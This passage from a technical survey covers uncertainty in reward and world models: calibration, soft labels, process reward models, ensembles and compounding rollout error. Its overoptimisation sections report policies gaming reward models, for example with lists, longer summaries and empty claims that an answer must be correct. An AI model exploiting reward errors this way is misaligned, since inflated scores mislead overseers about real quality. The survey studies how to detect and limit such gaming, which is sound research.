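where $\underline{p}_m$ is the average lower bound on the preference probability in bin $m$ and $f_m$ is the observed frequency. It penalises a lower bound only for being too high. (Upper bounds need no separate formula, because the test set includes a flipped copy of every pair.) Suppose a model predicts 0.75 for many pairs, with a range from 0.52 to 0.89, and annotators prefer the first answer in 60% of them. The prediction is off by 0.15, but the bound error is zero. A range from 0 to 1 for every pair would also have a bound error of zero.

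The ranges in *RewardUQ* are wide because each lower bound combines the lowest plausible score for one answer with the highest plausible score for the other. If the two scores have independent errors of equal size, this makes the range for their difference 41% wider than the standard formula for combining errors would give. The excess is larger if the scores share an error, because a shared error cancels in the difference. The confident-true rate partly compensates for this weakness of the bound error, because a model with very wide intervals makes few confident predictions.

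According to *RewardUQ*, ranking scores improved less and less with model size because larger models are more overconfident. This conclusion concerns the intervals, for which the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose as models grew. The preference probabilities show a different pattern. Those from the 0.6-billion-parameter model were mostly near 0.5, and the rest were slightly overconfident. The researchers deliberately trained no policy against these reward models, so the results hold only for a fixed set of answers.

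### What majority labels do to disagreement

RewardBench gives one preferred answer for each pair, so it cannot show whether a prediction of 0.6 matches a 60–40 split among people. Training data often don't record the split either. When several annotators judge the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority's choice (a hard label), so a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same training example.

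Training on majority labels makes a reward model overconfident about individual people's preferences. Suppose each annotator prefers the first answer with probability 0.6. The majority of five annotators then prefers it with probability 0.68, and the majority of 101 with probability 0.98. If the individual probability is 0.75, the majority of five prefers the first answer with probability 0.90. A model that fits the majority labels of five annotators perfectly will therefore predict 0.68 and 0.90 instead of 0.60 and 0.75, which nearly doubles the difference between its scores for the two answers. Collecting more votes per pair makes the problem worse if developers keep only the majority label.

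The alternative is a soft label, the share $\bar c$ of annotators who chose the first answer. The penalty for a predicted probability $p$ becomes

$$-\,\bar c \log p \;-\; (1-\bar c)\log(1-p)$$

and is lowest at $p = \bar c$. It equals the average of the usual penalties for the individual votes, so training on every vote separately has the same effect.

Developers lose the difference between preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 when they replace annotators' votes with a majority label. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) instead blames the Bradley–Terry loss, and recommends soft labels and strictly proper scores such as the Brier score. But the Bradley–Terry loss is the log score, which is also strictly proper. Training with it on even a single vote per pair, from a randomly chosen annotator, would lead to the correct probability given enough similar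 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry model on majority labels and another on all the votes in MultiPref, a dataset with four votes per pair. The model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 when most of them called a tie. Training on all the votes lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.13 to 0.09, so the probabilities did not separate clear cases from ties any better.

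Soft labels alone also cannot separate indifference from conflict. A Bradley–Terry model represents both by a small difference in score, whether everyone finds the two answers about equally good or half of the people love one and half love the other. A distributional reward model instead gives each answer a mean $r$ and a spread $s$ of opinions. If opinions follow bell curves, the probability that someone prefers the first answer is

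$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone cannot determine these quantities. For example, doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

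Their remedy is to ask two further questions about each single answer, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Let these questions correspond to thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ on the reward scale, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals the shares of people who say yes. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If 69% call another answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 0$. Its mean is also 1, but its spread is 2, so opinions about it differ twice as much.

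Fang and colleagues report better reward models and trained policies on four datasets with divided votes. But existing datasets rarely contain answers to these two questions, so the researchers generated the labels by applying two cut-offs to the scores of another reward model or a language-model judge. Each answer therefore has one machine-generated label instead of many human ones, and the spread the reward model learns depends partly on how hard the other model's score is to predict.

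The spread predicted by Lou and colleagues' reward model is also hard to interpret as human disagreement. They trained the model on HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer, but the standard release contains only combined ratings and leaves out the cases with the most disagreement. Still, accuracy on 2,000 held-out prompts was higher when the researchers discarded answers with a large spread. The spread was also larger on arithmetic problems, which they used as a stand-in for unfamiliar prompts. Arithmetic problems have correct answers, so differences in taste cannot explain the increase. The spread seems to include some epistemic uncertainty, although the researchers meant it to measure only aleatoric uncertainty.

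### Checks against repeated human votes

Testing whether a reward model predicts annotator disagreement requires several votes on the same pair of responses, and few datasets have them. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of differences between groups of annotators, rejected two well-known datasets, PRISM because it has only one participant per conversation and HelpSteer2 because its standard release does not identify annotators. Zhang and colleagues had earlier released HelpSteer2's individual ratings as a separate dataset.

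MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four votes each, which is enough to test averages but not single predictions. If people are evenly split, the share observed in four votes has a standard error of 0.25. Even a model that predicted the true split exactly would then have an average squared error of 0.0625 against the observed shares.

The distributional models of Zhang and colleagues were better than standard reward models at recognising pairs on which people disagree. The researchers measured the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair of this kind as more contentious than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Guessing would score 0.5, and the distributional models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares whole distributions of predicted scores with repeated human ratings. The predicted distributions had more than one peak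 more often when ratings were more polarised, a pattern that a single bell curve cannot represent.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses an ensemble of reward models to represent disagreement among annotators. It builds the ensemble one model at a time, up to eight, so that the share of models preferring an answer comes close to the share of annotators who prefer it. On four datasets, small ensembles matched the votes better than the best possible single model that always picks the majority's answer. That baseline is easy to beat, because a model that only picks winners is off by 0.25 when three of four annotators prefer an answer, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can output 0.75. The ensemble's main advantage is that its members have different patterns of preference, which could represent different groups of people.

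Unlike disagreement in the ensembles of Gleave and Irving, disagreement in such an ensemble measures how much people differ, so it is aleatoric. A system that used it to select pairs for further labelling would use its labelling budget on pairs on which people's tastes differ.

Reward model scores also correlate less with human scores where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of answers to open-ended prompts, compared model scores with human scores on 500 items. For one 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation fell from 0.25 on all the items to 0.11 on the 325 with the most disagreement. Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect reward model, because removing the items on which people agree leaves a higher proportion of near-ties, which a limited number of votes cannot rank reliably.

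The right probability also depends on whose votes are counted. Each MultiPref pair has two votes from crowdworkers and two from experts, and *Whose Gold?* found large disagreement between such groups on individual pairs. If crowdworkers mostly prefer one answer and experts the other, a prediction of 0.5 can be calibrated for the combined votes but wrong for each group.

### Process reward models

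A process reward model scores a partial solution, such as the first three steps of a calculation, so that a search can abandon bad attempts early. Developers often interpret the score as the probability that the solution will end in the correct answer. They can test this without human votes by having a language model finish the same partial solution several times and using a program to count the correct answers.

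*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) did this for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and then completed every partial solution eight more times. The problems were the 500 competition problems in MATH500 and the 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition. The main process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, usually gave scores that were too high. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500 and between 0.24 and 0.51 on the AIME, depending on the language model.

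The success rate depends on the language model that continues the solution as well as on the text so far. In one attempt, Llama-3.2-1B solves 23% of the MATH500 problems and Qwen-2.5-7B solves 80%. A process reward model receives only the problem and the steps. Before the first step, its input is the same for both language models, so its average score must be at least 28 percentage points away from one of the two success rates. More training data cannot fix this unless the data or the input specify which language model will continue.

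Part of the gap may also come from how the score is interpreted. Some process reward models learn from labels that mark each step as right or wrong. A solution with no steps yet has no mistakes, so a high score can be a fair assessment of the work so far but a poor prediction of whether the final answer will be correct.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The standard error is about 0.18 if the true rate is 0.5 and 0.11 if it is 0.9. A partial solution with four successes in eight could easily have a true rate of 0.3 or 0.7. Halving the error would require 32 continuations. The noise largely averages out in a bin with many partial solutions, so it cannot explain an ECE of 0.5. But partial solutions to the same problem are not independent, and the AIME results come from only 60 problems.

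To correct the scores, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the process reward model on the success rates of the language model that would use it, measured on 500 separate MATH problems. They used the pinball loss to train it to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate instead of a single score. The table compares the ECE of the 50% quantile with that of the original score.

| Language model | Problems | Solved in one attempt | ECE before | ECE after |
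|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH500 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME | 14% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The ECE fell for all six language models on both sets of problems. A variant that gives every bin equal weight rose slightly in two of the twelve cases, both on MATH500. But the paper's "before" values for the two measures are identical for all six models on MATH500, which suggests an error in one of the columns.

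The lowest ECE in the table is the least impressive because Llama-3.2-1B almost never solves an AIME problem. A model that predicts a success rate near zero for every partial solution would be almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing better solutions from worse ones.

Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, apply the same formula to every score. They worked fairly well when the scores were consistently too high, but they did poorly on the AIME. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a success rate of 0.7 on MATH problems and 0.2 on AIME problems, no single formula can correct both. Fine-tuning can correct both because the network takes the problem and the steps as input.

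Correct probabilities matter when a system uses them to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one correct solution is

$$N = \frac{\log 0.01}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. This is 7 for $p = 0.5$ and 2 for $p = 0.9$. If the score is 0.9 but the true rate is 0.5, the system makes two attempts and has a 75% chance of a correct one instead of 99%.

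Park and colleagues tested this rule on MATH500 with a limit of 64 attempts per problem. With the original scores, the system averaged 1.04 attempts per problem for every language model, and accuracy with Llama-3.2-1B stayed at 23%. Always making 64 attempts and picking the one with the highest score raised it to 48%. With the corrected 10% quantile, the system reached 46% with about 41 attempts per problem. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it reached 84% with about 15 attempts, compared with 85% for all 64. On the AIME, the system with the corrected model still used more than 90% of the maximum number of attempts for every language model.

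Some of these attempts may be unnecessary, because the network learns its quantiles from noisy success rates. Suppose a group of partial solutions all have a true rate of exactly 0.5. With eight continuations each, the 10% quantile of the observed rates is 0.25. If the network learns this value, the method will make 17 attempts when 7 would be enough. The noise therefore makes the lower quantile too low, which uses more computing time than necessary but does not reduce the chance of finding a correct solution.

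Good calibration did not make a process reward model good at choosing between solutions. ReasonEval, another model in the study, was fairly well calibrated before any correction. But when it chose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B to each MATH500 problem, its choices were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for a single attempt. The poorly calibrated Qwen reward model's choices were right 86% of the time.

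## Does reward uncertainty stay reliable when a policy is trained against it?

Policy training favours answers that the reward model scores too highly, so good results on held-out data may not hold during training. Overoptimisation occurs when predicted reward keeps rising while true quality falls. An uncertainty estimate could prevent this if it rose on the overrated answers. In experiments, ensembles often reduce overoptimisation, but they miss errors that all their members share, which the policy still learns to exploit.

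### How training finds a reward model's errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of paid human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

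They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

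where RL stands for reinforcement learning and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for best-of-$n$. The gold reward then peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, with a value of 0.63. At 60,000 answers it has fallen to 0.58. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards.

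The optimiser's curse alone does not explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy's errors are independent bell-curve noise, the chosen answer is worse than it looks, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error must be involved. Candidates include rare but very large errors, and errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

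Rare errors matter because training multiplies them. A common objective is to maximise the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original policy $\pi_0$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose all answers to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates one kind by 1.5, and the original policy writes that kind once in a million answers. With $\lambda = 1$, such answers remain extremely rare. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their probability grows by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, before normalisation, and they make up 77% of the new policy's answers. A held-out test with 10,000 of the original policy's answers would almost certainly contain no example of the error.

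More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simple model in which each possible answer has an independent true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If no comparison includes an answer, its expected reward is just the average, so choosing it gains nothing on average. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain over the original policy is at most

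$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has no data to support it. If $p = 1$, raising $M$ from 300,000 to 3 million increases this limit by only 8%. The model leaves out any generalisation from one answer to similar ones, which is the main purpose of a reward model. Even so, a scaling law of this form fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely, with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99%.

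### Turning uncertainty into a lower reward

A natural defence is pessimism, or lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three from one formula.

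Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for an answer, for example the members' scores with equal weights. Imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with another distribution $q$ to make the expected reward low, but who pays a fine of $b$ times the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_q[r] + b\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \,\big\}$$

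To find it, define a distribution $q^*$ that shifts weight towards low rewards:

$$q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\, e^{-r/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = -b \log\big(q^*(r)/p(r)\big) - b \log Z$. If we substitute this into the adversary's total, it becomes

$$b\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) - b \log Z$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The adversary's best choice is therefore $q = q^*$, which leaves

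$$\tilde r = -b \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

If $b$ is very large, the fine keeps the adversary at $p$, and the formula gives the mean. As $b$ approaches zero, changing the distribution costs nothing, and the formula gives the lowest score in the ensemble. In between, expanding the formula in powers of $1/b$ gives

$$\tilde r = \text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2b} + \dots$$

The remaining terms depend on skewness and other features of the distribution's shape. They vanish for a bell curve, so subtracting a multiple of the variance is exact in that case and otherwise an approximation.

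Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance, dividing by $K-1 = 9$, is 1.6.

| $b$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2$b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 | No lower limit |

At $b = 1$, the adversary raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%. At $b = 0.25$, the bell-curve formula gives −1.80, which is below all ten members' scores, so no weighted average of them could produce it.

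Hahami and colleagues still recommend the bell-curve formula for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate the shape of a distribution from a few scores. But the variance is also hard to estimate with so few. With five members, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of 71%, so a penalty that should be 0.8 will often come out as low as 0.2 or as high as 1.4.

The derivation does not determine how pessimistic to be. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $b$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, although they note that the two could differ. Coste and colleagues often used a KL weight of 0.01, which would imply subtracting 50 times the variance, but in one training experiment they subtracted 0.1 times the variance. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments that could show which multiplier works better.

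A shared error passes through the formula unchanged. If every member's score is too high by 1, then $\tilde r$ is too high by 1 for every value of $b$, and this includes the minimum.

### Giving uncertain answers less influence

Pan and colleagues leave the reward as it is and reduce the influence of uncertain answers on training. Their method modifies GRPO, a common training algorithm in which the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes an answer more or less likely.

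In their example, a prompt asks for a brief and practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, and a long answer full of buzzwords gets 20. The four rewards in the group average 9, so the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the long one has an advantage of +1.66. Training would therefore make the long answer more likely, even though it is worse.

Pan and colleagues convert the width of each answer's predicted reward interval into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the variance $s^2$ of the true rewards. The new advantage is

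$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_i^2} \times \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{s}$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 8 for the bad answer and 1 for the other three. The bad answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to 0.63. But the good answer's advantage changes from −0.15 to −0.19, so training discourages it slightly more than before. The method gives the bad answer less weight, but the inflated reward of 20 still counts fully in the group's mean. (The conversion also divides the full width of the interval by a number meant for half the width, which makes the noise variance four times too large for a bell curve.)

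The method can help only if the intervals are wide for answers that exploit the reward model, and the pinball loss does not ensure this. Pan and colleagues calibrate the intervals on held-out data, but the coverage guarantee depends on new answers coming from the same distribution as the calibration data, which stops being true once the policy changes. On fixed test sets, their model predicted rewards well for the half of cases with the narrowest intervals, explaining 54% of the variance in HelpSteer ratings against 53% for the best alternatives. They claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they do not train a policy in the reported experiments and leave that test to future work.

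### What happened when researchers trained policies against ensembles

Coste and colleagues did optimise policies, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. Their main ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, but each had a different random seed for fine-tuning, which set the final layer's starting values and the order of the data. In a second version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

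With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than single reward models when the labels had no noise, and about 75% higher when they did. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance led to no overoptimisation, but using its mean reward did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that its performance improved much less.

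Disagreement also grew, as it should when a policy starts giving unfamiliar answers. When the policy maximised the mean score, the variance between members rose almost threefold during training without label noise, and about 2.5-fold with it. With a variance penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. The smaller rise shows that the policy avoided answers on which the members disagreed, but the scores could still be wrong, because the penalty also favours answers that all the members overrate.

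*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that even three linear heads on one shared network reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. Its gold and reward models both came from the OPT family of language models.

These experiments favour ensembles because the gold model labels the training data and also serves as the ground truth. The flipped labels are wrong at random, whereas human annotators also make systematic mistakes that every ensemble member would learn.

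Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They compared fine-tuning ensembles, whose members are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, with pretraining ensembles, whose members are pretrained separately with different starting parameters and samples of text.

When a reward model with 3 billion parameters chose the best of 64 summaries of each Reddit post, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. An ensemble of models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run would therefore detect less than half of the overestimate that comparison across pretraining runs reveals. Even 2.35 may be too high, because all the models learned from the same human labels.

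The type of ensemble also affected summary quality. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original policy 85.3% of the time when it was chosen with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. The ensemble figures use the mean of the members' scores. Other combination rules gave similar results, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

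The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy moves further. The table gives the larger reward model's score for summaries from the trained policies. A lower KL weight allows more optimisation.

| Reward model size | Source of the reward | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.03 | KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Fine-tuning ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
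| 220 million | Pretraining ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Fine-tuning ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million | Pretraining ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With the smaller reward models, quality fell at the lowest KL weight for the single model, the fine-tuning ensemble and the pretraining ensemble. With the larger ones, it fell slightly for the first two but kept rising for the pretraining ensemble. The evaluator was trained on the same human labels as the reward models, so it may have missed errors they shared. Scores from a separate language model, which was not trained on those labels, showed more overoptimisation than the evaluator's scores did.

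Some errors survived even in the pretraining ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, both when it was trained against the ensemble and when it was trained against three of the five members individually. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward measured factual accuracy, the policies learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

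The researchers showed these failures with the mean score. A stricter rule might have limited the lists if some members did not favour them. It would have limited the length of summaries much less, because they grew substantially for every member.

### When can averaging work?

In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that ensembles reduce the damage from errors in reward models. If a policy maximises the mean of $n$ reward models under a KL penalty, the gap between its true reward and that of a policy trained on the true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 5 reward models to 500 would cut the gap to about a tenth.

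The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent and that their average over many training runs equals the true reward. If every model overrates long summaries, the average converges to the true reward plus that bias, and the policy learns to write long summaries however many members the ensemble has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave systematic bias to future work. The multiplier on $1/\sqrt{n}$ also depends on the KL weight, so a developer cannot use the theorem to determine how many members are enough for a policy that moves far from its starting point.

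The analysis that Afrin and Shihab published in August 2026 drops the assumption that judges' errors are independent. Disagreement reflects only the errors that judges do not share, so an ensemble whose judges agree more can have a less accurate mean score. Suppose two ensembles each have four judges whose errors have a variance of 1. In the first, the errors are independent, so the disagreement (the average squared distance of a score from the ensemble's mean) is 0.75, and the mean's error has a variance of 0.25. In the second, the judges share 80% of the error variance, so the disagreement is only 0.15, but the mean's error has a variance of 0.85.

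Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the highest-scoring of $N$ answers is overrated on average. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the bound, apart from any constant offset, is $\sqrt{2v\log N}$, where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error. With 1,000 answers, the bound is 1.9 for the independent judges and 3.4 for the others. With a million answers, both bounds are 41% higher.

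The bound also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, as long as the errors stay centred and become no more variable each time it reacts. This condition is hard to defend for a policy that learns from the scores, because learning leads it to answers with unusually large errors. Afrin and Shihab state that their guarantee does not cover policy training in which the condition fails. They also tried to derive a guaranteed limit from real data, using 80 mathematics problems for the measurement, but the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

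The optimistic and sceptical results are compatible. Random label noise and randomness in fine-tuning cause errors that differ between ensemble members, and averaging removes much of this error. The 75% gain with noisy labels suggests that this can help a lot. Averaging doesn't remove errors caused by shared training data and pretraining. As optimisation continues, these shared errors make up more of what the policy can still exploit, so success at moderate optimisation pressure is weak evidence about what happens after longer training.

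### Evaluators from different companies

If shared pretraining is the problem, an ensemble of evaluators from different companies should do better. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested one in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a language model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The reward did not use the answer key.

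When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as with rewards based on the answer key. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assertions that the answer had to be correct, and many repeated the final answer over and over.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but the late collapse happened again. The policy found empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

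Averaging logarithms already penalises disagreement. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31. The collapse therefore suggests that strong disagreement had become rare. The result is limited evidence about ensembles in general, because all four evaluators were small models prompted with a question rather than trained as reward models, and one of them was the policy itself, which changed during training. Rentschler and Roberts also did not test taking the minimum score or applying a variance penalty.

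Information from outside the ensemble did help. Accuracy stayed stable when a single evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly when the share was 1%.

So few answers may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". An empty phrase that raises this probability from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the reward by 0.04. If an evaluator with access to the correct answer gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9. One such penalty in 100 problems lowers the average reward by 0.07, while empty phrases on the other 99 raise it by about 0.04.

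## Does a world model's uncertainty grow with its error over long predictions?

In a rollout, a world model's predictions become its next inputs. Its errors tend to grow with the length of the rollout, and its uncertainty estimate should grow with them. In tests so far, ensemble disagreement has often ranked the errors of long rollouts well but been far smaller than the errors themselves. In some models that work from camera images, the disagreement shrinks while the error keeps growing.

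### How errors compound

Suppose a world model's prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$ when it starts from the true state. Suppose also that two starting points a distance $d$ apart lead to predictions at most $L \times d$ apart. At each step after the first, the model multiplies the error it already has by at most $L$ and adds a new error of at most $\epsilon$. After $H$ steps, the total error is at most

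$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $H\epsilon$ if $L = 1$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 cm, the limit after 100 steps is 2 cm for $L = 0.95$, 10 cm for $L = 1$ and 261 cm for $L = 1.05$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of bound to a 2018 paper by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a version for models that predict a compressed code. Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound, because errors from different steps may cancel.

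Training affects whether a world model amplifies its errors. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested models that predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The test started two copies of a model from almost identical internal states, gave them the same commands, and measured how the gap between them changed. Over a two-second rollout, the gap grew by a factor of 3.4 in models trained only on one-step predictions, but shrank by a factor of 2.4 in models trained on their own 8-step rollouts. The one-step models had 14% smaller errors one step ahead, but 2.6 times larger errors after 100 steps.

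A shrinking gap shows only that the two predictions are getting closer to each other, and both may be approaching the wrong state. In one group of 97 models, 17 made worse predictions after 100 steps than they would have made by assuming that nothing changes. For 15 of those 17, the gap did not grow.

### Three ways to run an ensemble forward

An ensemble produces several predictions of the next state, so a rollout needs a rule for choosing the next input. The software can pick a member at random at each step and continue from its prediction. It can let each member continue from its own earlier predictions. Or it can average the predictions and give the average to every member.

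Suppose a cart moves at constant speed, and each of five networks misjudges the distance per step by its own fixed amount. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. The table gives the typical spread of the networks' predictions and the typical error of their average after 100 steps.

| | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, random member at each step | 1.0 cm | 0.32 cm |
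| Spread, each member on its own path | 10 cm | 3.2 cm |
| Spread, all members given the average | 0.1 cm | 0.03 cm |
| Error of the average prediction | 4.5 cm | 9.6 cm |

When a randomly chosen network from the ensemble makes the prediction at each step, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so the spread grows only with the square root of the number of steps. When each network continues from its own predictions, it repeats the same mistake at each of the 100 steps, and the spread grows as fast as the error. When every network continues from the average prediction, their earlier differences are removed at each step, so the spread after 100 steps is no larger than after one.

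If each network represents a hypothesis about the world, using the same network for a whole predicted path is consistent, because a hypothesis that is true at the first step is still true at the hundredth. Picking a new network at each step is the same mistake as treating a coin of unknown bias as known to be fair.

When ensemble members share errors, the spread of their predictions is only a third of the actual error, even if each member follows its own path. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls five members inadequate for long rollouts and uses 100, but adding members does not close the gap between spread and error.

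### How Infoprop separates noise from ignorance

According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, rollouts from probabilistic ensembles usually pick a random member at each step. The rollout then contains both the noise the members predict and the differences between them. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this overstates how random the environment is. The excess randomness can also take a rollout to states where the members disagree more, which adds still more randomness. A policy trained on such rollouts learns to cope with randomness that the environment does not have.

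Their method, Infoprop, first combines the members' predictions into one distribution. For members with means $\mu_k$ and noise variances $\sigma_k^2$, the combined noise variance $v$ and mean $\bar\mu$ are

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac{v}{K}\sum_k \frac{\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}$$

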